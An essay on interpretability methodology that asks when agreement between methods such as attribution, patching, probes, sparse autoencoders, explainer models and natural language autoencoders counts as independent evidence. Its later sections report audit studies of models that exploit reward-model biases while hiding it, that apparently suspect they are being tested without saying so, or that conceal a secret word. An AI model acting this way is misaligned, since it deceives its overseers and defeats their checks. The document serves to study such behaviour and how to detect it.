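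The tests didn't all share this weakness equally. A sample that was 95% DNA and 5% active protein would have given roughly the same results for composition, ultraviolet absorption, movement in an electric field and weight, so those four tests were hardly evidence against the critics. The enzyme tests bear more directly on which molecule was active. The critics could say that the protein-degrading enzymes failed to reach a protein covered in nucleic acid, but then they also had to explain why destroying the DNA stopped the effect, perhaps by saying that the protein needed its covering.

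Avery's conclusion is now standard biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a study in which Eleonora Cresto concludes that the evidence was inconclusive at the time and that both sides were reasonable. Similarly, if a probe, a label and an ablation all use the direction from one sparse autoencoder, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but the label may well be correct.

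### Four attribution methods that give one answer

Some interpretability methods share so much that their agreement is a matter of algebra. Input attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input. Suppose a classifier scores how legal a passage is by looking only for "hereby" and "hereinafter", and writes 1 for each word that is present and 0 for each that is absent. Here are four ways to divide the credit:

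- **Gradient × input** multiplies each input by the slope of the score at that point.
- **Occlusion** sets one input to zero and records how much the score falls.
- **Integrated gradients** averages the slope along a straight line from an all-zero input to the real one, and multiplies by the input.
- **Shapley values**, which SHAP estimates, average how much a word adds to the score over every order in which someone could add the words.

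The passage contains both words. The table shows the credit each method gives them under two different scoring rules.

| Method | Score = 3 × "hereby" + 2 × "hereinafter" | Score = "hereby" + "hereinafter", but never above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 3 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 3 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

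With the first rule, all four methods agree perfectly and are right. But they would agree for any rule that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so someone who has run one of them learns nothing from running the other three.

The second rule is more worrying. Either word is enough for the full score, so removing one makes no difference while the other is still there. Gradient × input and occlusion therefore agree in giving neither word any importance, although the passage would score zero if both words were removed. They make the same mistake because both measure the effect of changing one word while the other stays the same.

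Real networks are more complicated, but they share much of this structure. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Marco Ancona and colleagues proved that several separately invented methods are equivalent under certain conditions. For example, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives exactly the same result as gradient × input in networks whose only activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

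*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all fit a simple model to the network in the neighbourhood of an input. The methods differ in how they define the neighbourhood and how they measure the fit. So agreement between two of them mostly confirms that the simple model fits in both neighbourhoods, but it isn't independent evidence that the simple model describes what the network does.

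Methods that share an assumption can still disagree, as the conflicts between SHAP and LIME show. The shared assumption matters here because it affects how much their agreement counts as evidence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this way of comparing methods beyond attribution. It describes any explanation by the questions the explanation must answer about the network, the form it may take, and the measure of whether those answers are right. A researcher can write down all three for a probe and for a circuit, even though they look very different, and see which ones match.

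### An approximation and the thing it approximates

Activation patching swaps in a component's activations from another prompt. If *m* is a measure of the output, such as how strongly the model prefers Paris to Rome, and the component's activations change from **a** to **a**′, the effect is

*m*(**a**′) − *m*(**a**)

This takes a separate run for every component, which is expensive in a big network. Attribution patching estimates the same quantity from the slope:

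(**a**′ − **a**) · ∂*m*/∂**a**

A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find slopes, gives ∂*m*/∂**a** for every component at once. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy used two ordinary runs and one backward pass to estimate the importance of every connection in a network, then cut the least important ones.

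If the two kinds of patching agree about a component, the researcher learns that the slope was a good enough approximation, but not whether patching was the right experiment. Both kinds use the same pairs of prompts, the same division of the network into components and the same measure of the output.

Activation patching, attribution patching and ablation also change one component at a time, so they have the same problem that occlusion had with the two words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers who ablate part of a language model sometimes find that other parts compensate, which they call the hydra effect. All three methods might then show no effect for an important component.

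### Concepts as directions

For the legal-text feature, the most important shared assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and steering all rely on it. In steering, a researcher adds a direction to the activations as the network runs and looks at how the output changes. All three methods could agree about a concept even if the network stores it in some other way.

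Suppose a network stores the months as twelve points on a circle, in order, so that it can compute "three months after November" with a quarter turn. Along the direction from the centre of the circle to December, December scores 1, November and January score 0.87, and June scores −1. A probe with a cutoff of 0.9 will pick out December every time. A sparse autoencoder can have a feature with the same cutoff that is active only on December. If a researcher pushes the activations far enough in that direction, the network will probably start producing text about December.

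Three methods agree that the network has a December feature, and in a limited sense it does. But a researcher who repeated this for every month would find twelve separate features and miss the circle they form, along with how the network does arithmetic with months. More probes and autoencoders wouldn't help. She would have to think of the circle and test it, for instance by rotating the activations by 30 degrees and checking whether the answer moves forward by a month.

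The agreement has some value here, because steering adds evidence that the direction affects the output, which neither of the other methods can give. But the three methods can't support the assumption they all start from.

### Scoring new tools against old answers

Agreement can also be built in when people develop a method. A researcher who invents a new way to find circuits needs to show that it works, but real language models have no known correct circuits to check it against. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) says that existing metrics apply only to specific methods or specific artificial tasks, and that there is no way to compare different methods across many tasks. The obvious alternative is to check whether the new method finds the circuits earlier researchers found.

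In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and colleagues tested their program, ACDC, on a known circuit, which GPT-2 Small, a small OpenAI language model, uses to compare numbers. ACDC kept 68 of the network's 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Syed, Rager and Conmy then also scored attribution patching by how well it recovered known circuits, and reported that it did better on average than ACDC and the other methods they tried.

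The earlier researchers had found those circuits largely by patching, so these scores partly measure how well one kind of patching reproduces another. Suppose the true circuit has 30 connections, and the earlier researchers also listed 30, but only 24 of theirs are right. A perfect new method would score 80%, because only 24 of its 30 connections are on their list. A method that returned the researchers' list, mistakes included, would score 100%.

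If developers keep whichever version scores highest, their tools will agree more with the old ones over time, whether or not they are getting better. Van Fraassen raised this problem about microscopes that engineers adjust to match one another. The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar circle in physics, the experimenter's regress, in which people trust a result because the instrument is good and know the instrument is good because it gives the right result. Culp thinks independent methods offer a way out, and they do, but only if nobody has used one of them to tune the other.

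Recovering known circuits is still a sensible check, since a program that finds none of a carefully studied circuit probably has a bug. Developers who want to replace a slow method with a fast one should also want the two to agree. But it is a mistake to then count the fast method's results as independent evidence.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a better kind of test in their discussion of fruitfulness, their term for how well an explanation predicts data that was not available when it was proposed. Researchers could score a circuit finder on whether its circuit predicts the effects of interventions that neither the old nor the new method has used.

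### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. It ran a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for that, so some were bound to come out positive by chance.

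*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a complete analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. Its example is an untrained BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and found correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. The correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

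The correlations are easier to explain than the probe's success. If someone runs 600 tests at the 5% threshold, about 30 will pass by chance, and a standard correction removes most of them. The probe probably succeeds because a network with random weights still gives each word its own arbitrary set of numbers, and averaging these over a sentence preserves some information about which words were in it. The probe can then learn that "dreadful" indicates negative sentiment, even though the network is untrained.

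The best-known test of this kind is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down. After each step they compared the saliency maps with the originals. If a map explains what the network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Maps from plain gradients and from a method called Grad-CAM did change. Those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the upper layers were random.

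In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained the network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Some methods gave similar maps for this network and for one trained on the correct labels. Some of the maps also looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network. Guided backpropagation agrees quite well with an edge detector, probably because both respond to the picture. Methods that multiply by the input, such as gradient × input and integrated gradients, have a related problem, because the picture itself is visible in the resulting map.

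A method that fails this test isn't necessarily wrong about the trained network. Its map may highlight a bird both before and after someone scrambles the network because the bird is the only thing in the picture, and a good map would also have highlighted it. Even with random weights, a network's architecture still passes on the edges and textures in an image, and a map may be describing that correctly. But a map that stays the same can't be evidence of what the network learned, since it would have looked the same if the network had learned nothing.

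Thomas Heap and colleagues did the equivalent for sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models of various sizes and on copies of the same models with random weights. An explainer model then labeled the features, and a scorer tested the labels. The scores and the usual measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations were similar for the trained and random models.

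The labels of the random network's features might be true. A label that correctly describes a feature as active on the word "shall" deserves a good score. In their own shuffled model, Bricken and colleagues could interpret only simple features like this one, so a feature that responds to legal text in many different wordings would be much harder to get from a random network. An average over thousands of features hides this difference, because single-word features can raise the score in both random and trained networks.

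The problem is not limited to autoencoders and saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar results for circuit discovery and for causal abstraction, a method that intervenes on a network to test whether it carries out a proposed algorithm. The paper recommends running every analysis on a random version of the network as well. In its own test of this on probing, the comparison eliminated some of the false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The paper calls this a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may all beat the random network.

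Researchers can apply the same check to agreement between two methods. If a probe and an autoencoder feature match on legal text, a researcher could repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. Suppose the two methods match for 80% of concepts in the trained network and 70% in the random one. A match then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.14 as evidence that the network has learned the concept, which would raise a probability of 50% to 53%. If the methods match for only 5% of concepts in the random copy, the ratio is 16 and the probability rises to 94%.

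### What pairs of methods share

Here are some pairs of methods, starting with those that have most in common.

| Pair | Data | Assumption | Measure | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | The same passage | Slopes are a fair guide to what each word contributes | The same output score | The same reader, with the same expectations, looks at both |
| Activation patching and attribution patching | The same pairs of prompts | It is enough to change one component at a time | The same measure of the output | The same person chose the prompts and the behaviour |
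| A new circuit finder and a circuit found by hand | Usually the same prompts | As above, if both use patching | The old circuit is the standard for the new one | Earlier researchers decided what belongs in the circuit |
| An autoencoder feature and steering with its direction | Can differ | The concept is a direction, and this is the right one | Different: activity on texts, and changes in output | Whoever named the feature may look for that name in the output |
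| A linear probe and an autoencoder feature | The same layer, often the same documents | The concept is a direction | Different: accuracy on labels, and rebuilding activations | Separate, if different people label the texts and the feature |
| A linear probe and ablation of a whole component | Can differ | Little, since ablation of a component doesn't assume directions | Different: accuracy on labels, and damage to the output | Both need someone to say what counts as legal text |
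| A neuron's incoming weights and its response to drawings | None needed for the weights | The neuron is a sensible unit to study | Different: the algorithm in the weights, and the strength of the response | Someone has to recognise a curve in both |

Probing and ablating a whole component share few assumptions. Examining a neuron's weights and measuring its response to drawings also share few, which is why agreement between those two was such good evidence for curve detectors. But methods this different are harder to compare because they produce different kinds of results. A probe gives a direction and ablation gives a drop in performance, so they can agree only on something vague, such as that the layer has to do with legal text. Two methods that both output a direction can agree in much more detail, partly because both rely on the assumption that there is a direction to find.

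The important question is whether the element the methods share could have produced their agreement if the explanation were false. The number of shared columns doesn't measure this. Avery's tests shared one step and differed in nearly everything else, and the critics attacked that step.

### Is a well-established assumption harmless?

Someone could defend the agreement between probes and autoencoders by saying that the linear assumption is now well supported. If that assumption were practically certain, Stegenga and Menon would consider it harmless, as they do wave optics.

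But fixation probably seemed well established too. Nanninga describes the method that microscopists adopted in 1958 as a breakthrough because it gave them reproducible images of the inside of a bacterium. Much of what they saw with it was really there, but nobody had shown that it didn't alter this particular membrane.

The linear assumption is in a similar position. There is plenty of evidence that many concepts correspond to directions, since people can read them with linear probes and change a model's behaviour by steering. But we need to know whether one particular concept in one layer is a direction. Suppose that 95% of concepts are directions, and that the tools would agree on a direction for the other 5% anyway. By the shared-fault calculation, the likelihood ratio for a particular concept can't be more than 20, however much the tools agree. That would raise the probability of a hypothesis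 from 20% to at most 83%.

Much of the evidence for the assumption also comes from probes, autoencoders and steering, the same methods whose agreement it is supposed to justify. By contrast, physicists tested wave optics in many ways that didn't involve microscopes, so a biologist comparing two microscopes can rely on it without arguing in a circle.

Researchers can test the assumption from outside. One test is to train a probe that can learn curved boundaries and see whether it does much better than a linear one. This isn't decisive, since a flexible probe may compute something the network never represents, and the linear probe for December would have passed this test anyway. Another test is to remove the direction and check whether the network still handles leases and wills normally. If it does, the network may also store legal text in some other form, or it may never have used the direction.

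## Explainer models that learned from the same data

Suppose a researcher gives the same forty snippets to explainer models from three companies, and all three label the feature "legal text". The labels may not be independent, even though the companies built their models separately, because the models learned from much of the same internet text and may have picked up the same mistakes from it. Researchers can't remove what a language model learned in training and see whether its label changes, as Nanninga could leave out the fixative and see what happened to the mesosomes. The practical question is therefore how often different models are wrong together.

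### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They compared every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. One has 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, has 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models guessing at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the other leaderboard, random guessing would give 13%, and the average pair matched 42% of the time.

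Some of this agreement comes from the questions. Exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, so even two students who had never met would match more than a third of the time when both were wrong. This doesn't make the models' agreement better evidence, but it does mean that switching to a model with completely different training may not help, because a misleading question may fool that model too. When models label a feature, a set of snippets that all come from contracts can mislead them in the same way.

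Kim and colleagues also found that, on the first leaderboard, sharing a company raises error agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture raises it by about 8. On Helm, sharing a company adds only 2 points, and accuracy matters much more. According to their regression, two Helm models of average accuracy choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so on about 74%. This may be because good models miss only hard questions, where one wrong option is especially attractive. The effect of accuracy is a problem for anyone who wants independent opinions, because the natural plan is to ask the best model from each company.

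Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Goel and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. As Kim and colleagues describe it, their measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gave each option.

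Agreement is also weaker evidence when models tend to fail on the same questions, which error agreement doesn't measure. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer 60% of the time (an error agreement of 60%). If their failures are unrelated, the odds that an answer they agree on is right are about 27 to 1. If half of each model's failures fall on questions the other also misses, the odds drop to about 12 to 1.

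### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from about a dozen companies on 305 four-option questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be a little high if it includes questions that only one model missed, because a single wrong answer would count as full agreement.

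A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average model was right about 75% of the time. If 15 models of that accuracy made unrelated errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help. It didn't beat the best model, but it beat the average one by almost ten points. Voting would have been a good choice for someone who had no answer key and so couldn't tell which model was best. Researchers comparing explainer models usually have no answer key either.

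Some of the shared failures have causes other than misconceptions. Every model got five questions wrong. Manrique and colleagues think one needed a document the models didn't have and another was ambiguous. Two others had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and the models tended to pick a concrete option instead. Explainer models with the same habit would rarely answer that a feature has no single meaning, and would instead give similar, plausible labels to a feature that doesn't deserve one.

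The models also fell into groups by ability rather than by company. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This comparison includes the right answers, though, and any two accurate models will agree on most of those.

### How many judges three correlated judges are worth

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. After Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the average correlation was 0.78.

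A standard formula converts a correlation like this into an effective number of judges. Suppose that *n* judges estimate the same quantity, each judge's errors have variance σ², and every pair of judges has an error correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent judges has variance σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

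*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

So three judges with a correlation of 0.78 reduce the error about as much as 1.2 independent judges would. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps:

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

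Spiro reports that human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so three people are equivalent to about two independent judges. The formula covers only errors that vary around zero, so it leaves out any bias that all the judges share, which averaging doesn't reduce. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points, and their average forecast was still 11 points too high.

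The correlation of 0.78 probably overstates how much the models have in common, because part of it comes from the outcomes. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and doesn't happen, every sensible forecast will have been too high. For a rough estimate of this effect, we can use Metaculus's human community, whose average squared error was 0.084, about half the variance of the models' errors. If nobody could have done better than the community, unpredictable outcomes alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5. The avoidable part of the models' errors would then also have a correlation of about 0.5, so three models would be worth about 1.5 independent ones.

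The formula applies to averages of numbers. A researcher could use it for three scorers that each predict how strongly a feature is active on a token, but it doesn't measure how much evidence three matching labels provide. For labels, the possibility of a shared fault limits the likelihood ratio, as in the earlier example where the chance of a shared fault was 0.1.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

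Software engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and a voting system choose the majority output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the underlying assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, all working from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases.

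Most of the programs passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Some students had made the same logical mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs.

The students who wrote Knight and Leveson's programs shared a specification, a similar education and a problem with hard parts, but they didn't copy one another and had no common training data in the modern sense. Correlated errors in language models may likewise not come only from their training text, since a completely new model would still face the same hard features. Knight and Leveson's programs failed so rarely that a vote could still remove most errors. A vote among models that are wrong a quarter of the time is much less able to tolerate shared errors.

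### From exam questions to feature labels

These studies all used questions with an answer key or a known outcome, and none measured explanations of what happens inside a network. Answering an exam question mostly requires recall, whereas a labelling prompt supplies the evidence for the model to summarize. Models that recall the same false fact about Colombian procedure might still read forty snippets differently, or they might agree even more because the snippets steer them all toward the same reading. So a researcher can't use the 60% or the 87% as the chance that two explainer models give the same wrong label.

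To get the right figure, a researcher would have several explainer models label the same features, whose correct labels are known, and count how often two wrong labels have the same meaning. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Qwen and Mistral models tested each other's labels. This is closer to the experiment needed than the exam studies are, but a label that passes with both models could still be a mistake they share.

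Using the same snippets is one way explainer models could make the same mistake. If the snippets all come from leases, even an explainer model with completely different training will probably write "legal text". Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Insights* that an explainer model's labels depend on the prompt, the explainer's fine-tuning and the dataset. Giving each explainer model snippets from a different collection of documents may therefore help more than using explainer models from different companies.

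Explainer models can also agree on a wrong label because they share labelling habits. Language models tend to name topics, so they are more likely to answer "legal and contractual language" than "the word *shall* after a noun", even when the second label is right. Changing the prompt may not fix this. Kim and colleagues cite a study of code generation in which different prompts and sampling settings did not make a single model's answers more varied. They also cite one in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

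A human reader might share the models' biases. Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus community's biases across five topics closely matched those of Spiro's three models, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro thinks the models inherited their biases from human writing. The match is only weak evidence, because it covers just five topics and disappeared in later questions.

The scorer can also introduce error by making the same mistakes as the model it scores. Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each company score other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose such a judge is right on 85% of questions, a weaker model is right on 60%, and both are wrong on 12%. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the judge correctly accepts the weaker model's answer on 57% of questions and wrongly accepts it on another 7%, so the weaker model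 scores 64% instead of 60%. In the study, judges inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from their own company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

Scorers that test feature labels provide better evidence than agreement between explainer models, because the researcher checks their predictions against the feature's measured activity. A scorer can't pass a label just because it would have written the same one, but it may still interpret the label the same way as the explainer model. If both take "legal text" to include company reports and church constitutions, the label will score well for a feature that responds to all formal prose, though a lawyer who read the label would expect a much narrower feature. A scorer from another model family, or a person, would be more likely to reveal the mismatch.

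### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which introduces a way to check an explanation without a scorer, by rebuilding the activation from the words. The method trains two models together. An activation verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor tries to produce the original activation from that description alone. If the activation comes from the word "herein" in a lease, a description that mentions contracts should allow a closer reconstruction than one that mentions recipes.

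Let **h** be an activation, **ĥ** the reconstruction and **h̄** the average activation. The training loss is the average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖², and the researchers report

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²) / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

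The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target, the model whose activations are being explained. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from. A plain copy used as the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the descriptions. This training gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4.

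In the joint training that followed, the verbalizer wrote descriptions, the reconstructor learned to rebuild activations from them, and reinforcement learning rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a small reconstruction error. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to its earlier style. The final scores were 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

The reconstructor provides only weak independent evidence that the verbalizer's descriptions are true, because the two models began with the same weights, learned from the same Claude-written summaries, and then adapted to each other. They could even have developed a code that human readers would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning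 of the words. But both models could still have learned a mistaken way of describing text from the summaries. If Opus 4.5, which wrote them, tended to call all formal prose legal, both models would have learned to do the same, and the reconstruction would not have suffered. The researchers say that training on the summaries inevitably introduces biases and that they didn't study these carefully.

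### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the claims about the input text from each of the verbalizer's descriptions and check them against that text. A substantial share were false, and the share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more often right than specific ones. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

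A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The reconstructor also helped a little, because deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But this only held on average, and the researchers call it a weak way to verify a single claim. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and testing anything important by other means.

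### The checks on the audit findings

The researchers used the method when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and looked for independent support in each case study. Some of that support was much more independent than the rest.

| What the descriptions suggested | Check | What the check has in common with the verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 plans to end a couplet with "rabbit" | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and steering with the difference between the two reconstructions, changed the rhyme about half the time | The reconstructor |
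| An early version answered English prompts in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker | A search of the training data found English translations of prompts paired with untranslated answers | Almost nothing |
| Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator's answer of 492 and reported the 491 it had already worked out | An attribution graph, which traces how features affect an output, included features for numbers ending in 91 before the tool ran | The network, but not the verbalizer's weights or the summaries |
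| Opus 4.6 gives even numbers because it knows they earn a reward | Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steering produced more odd numbers | The reconstructor |
| Opus 4.6 suspects that it is in a test without saying so | The rate of such descriptions differed between tests and real use, and changed with steering and with more realistic prompts | The verbalizer makes every measurement |

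The training data is the best support in the table, because someone who misread the activations would be unlikely to find prompts and answers in mismatched languages. But the data only confirms why the model switched language, not that the activations at a particular word represented a Russian speaker.

The steering results are weaker evidence than they seem, even though they depend on the target model's behaviour, because the reconstructor translates the edited words into a direction and learned what words mean from the same summaries as the verbalizer. The behaviour in the reward experiment was also fragile, and it doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of Opus 4.6.

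It is harder to judge tests of whether a model secretly suspects it is being evaluated. The descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's own output never did. In ordinary coding sessions, the descriptions mentioned a test in 2 out of 50, and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. This is good evidence that the descriptions track a difference between tests and ordinary use, but it doesn't show what that difference is.

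### Picking out an activation and describing it truly

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows that a description picks out an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. In the paper's example, a description says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about vocabulary may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without making the reconstruction worse. A different false claim would do just as well if it led to a nearby activation.

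As with Hacking's platelets, evidence that something is there doesn't establish what it means. Šekrst and Geld apply this distinction to a model's hidden suspicion that it is being tested. An activation that represented artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark would also be more common in tests, respond to steering, and fade when someone made the prompts more realistic. The three checks therefore can't distinguish these readings from a belief about being tested.

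Šekrst and Geld also argue that independent checks are missing where people most need them. Researchers can check a description of a rhyme or a wrong sum, but in a production model with a hidden goal they would have nothing to compare the description with. Šekrst and Geld suggest taking a sample of the claims about what activations do, testing them by changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour, and labelling the rest as hypotheses. One test they propose is to edit the claim and use the reconstructor to steer the model. This takes little effort, but the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer, which is hard to reconcile with their requirement that a check be one the verbalizer's training could not have adapted to.

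Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a related test on a released verbalizer and reconstructor for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The test used the reconstructor to turn competing descriptions into activations, then picked the description whose activation was closest to the real one. It picked the verbalizer's own description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions written for other conversations, but only 60% of the time when the alternative was the same description with one claim altered, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark". With 35 conversations, the 95% interval for that 60% runs from 47% to 73%, which includes chance.

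The reconstructor's error depended mostly on how many words had changed. Altering one claim increased it by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that preserved every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Ranking descriptions by this error would therefore have favored the false description over the reworded true one.

These results may look worse than they are because Denamganaï treats the verbalizer's original description as true, although verbalizers often invent details. If a third of the claims had been false before they were altered, the reconstructor would have had no reason to prefer the originals in those cases, and its success rate on the other two thirds would be about 65%, which is still poor. The test also covers only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation, so it doesn't show how well the reconstructor judges claims about what a model plans or intends.

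Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conceded part of this in May, when they called the reconstructor a weak verifier and said that their findings about invented details applied only to claims about the input. The critiques give more reason to follow their advice, and to treat a high reconstruction score as no evidence for a claim about motives.

### Does it help to start from the target?

A copy of the target model already works with activations like the ones it has to describe, so it may be able to find information that an outside model would miss. But the copy also has the target's knowledge and blind spots, so its explanations are less independent evidence.

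Anthropic's researchers saw both effects when they audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. Its trainers had shown it made-up documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers in training. The documents listed 52 odd preferences of these models, such as chocolate in recipes, and Claude then learned to exploit most of them and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor using a verbalizer could find the root of this behaviour without seeing any training data, but an auditor using sparse autoencoders could not do so reliably. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study.

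The verbalizer had started as a copy of the planted model, however, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. Suppose it was given an activation from a recipe with chocolate and wrote "known reward model biases". The activation may have represented those biases, or it may have represented only chocolate in a recipe, and the verbalizer may have added the rest from its own training. The explanation would be useful to an auditor either way, because both cases show that the target had learned about the documents. In the second case, though, it would be a false explanation of the activation.

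A verbalizer copied from the model before the model was trained on the documents could not have memorized them, so the same description from that verbalizer would be much better evidence. But it might fail to read the later model's activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that verbalizers seem to transfer well between versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully.

Being close to the target can even make a verbalizer worse. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) ran the same kind of secret-word test on verbalizers like those of Karvonen and colleagues. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to hint at a secret word such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained some verbalizers on the original model's activations and others on the copies' activations, and asked each to name the word.

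For models trained only on the word game and willing to give hints, the results were:

| Verbalizer trained on activations from | Names the secret word | Names it or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

A verbalizer trained on the "leaf" model was bad at finding "leaf". A linear probe could still detect the word inside the verbalizer, but the information didn't reach its answer. A plausible reason is that the word was present in every activation during training, so it never helped the verbalizer tell one answer from another and the verbalizer learned to ignore it. All the verbalizers did worse on models that refused to discuss the secret, and the gaps between verbalizers were smaller.

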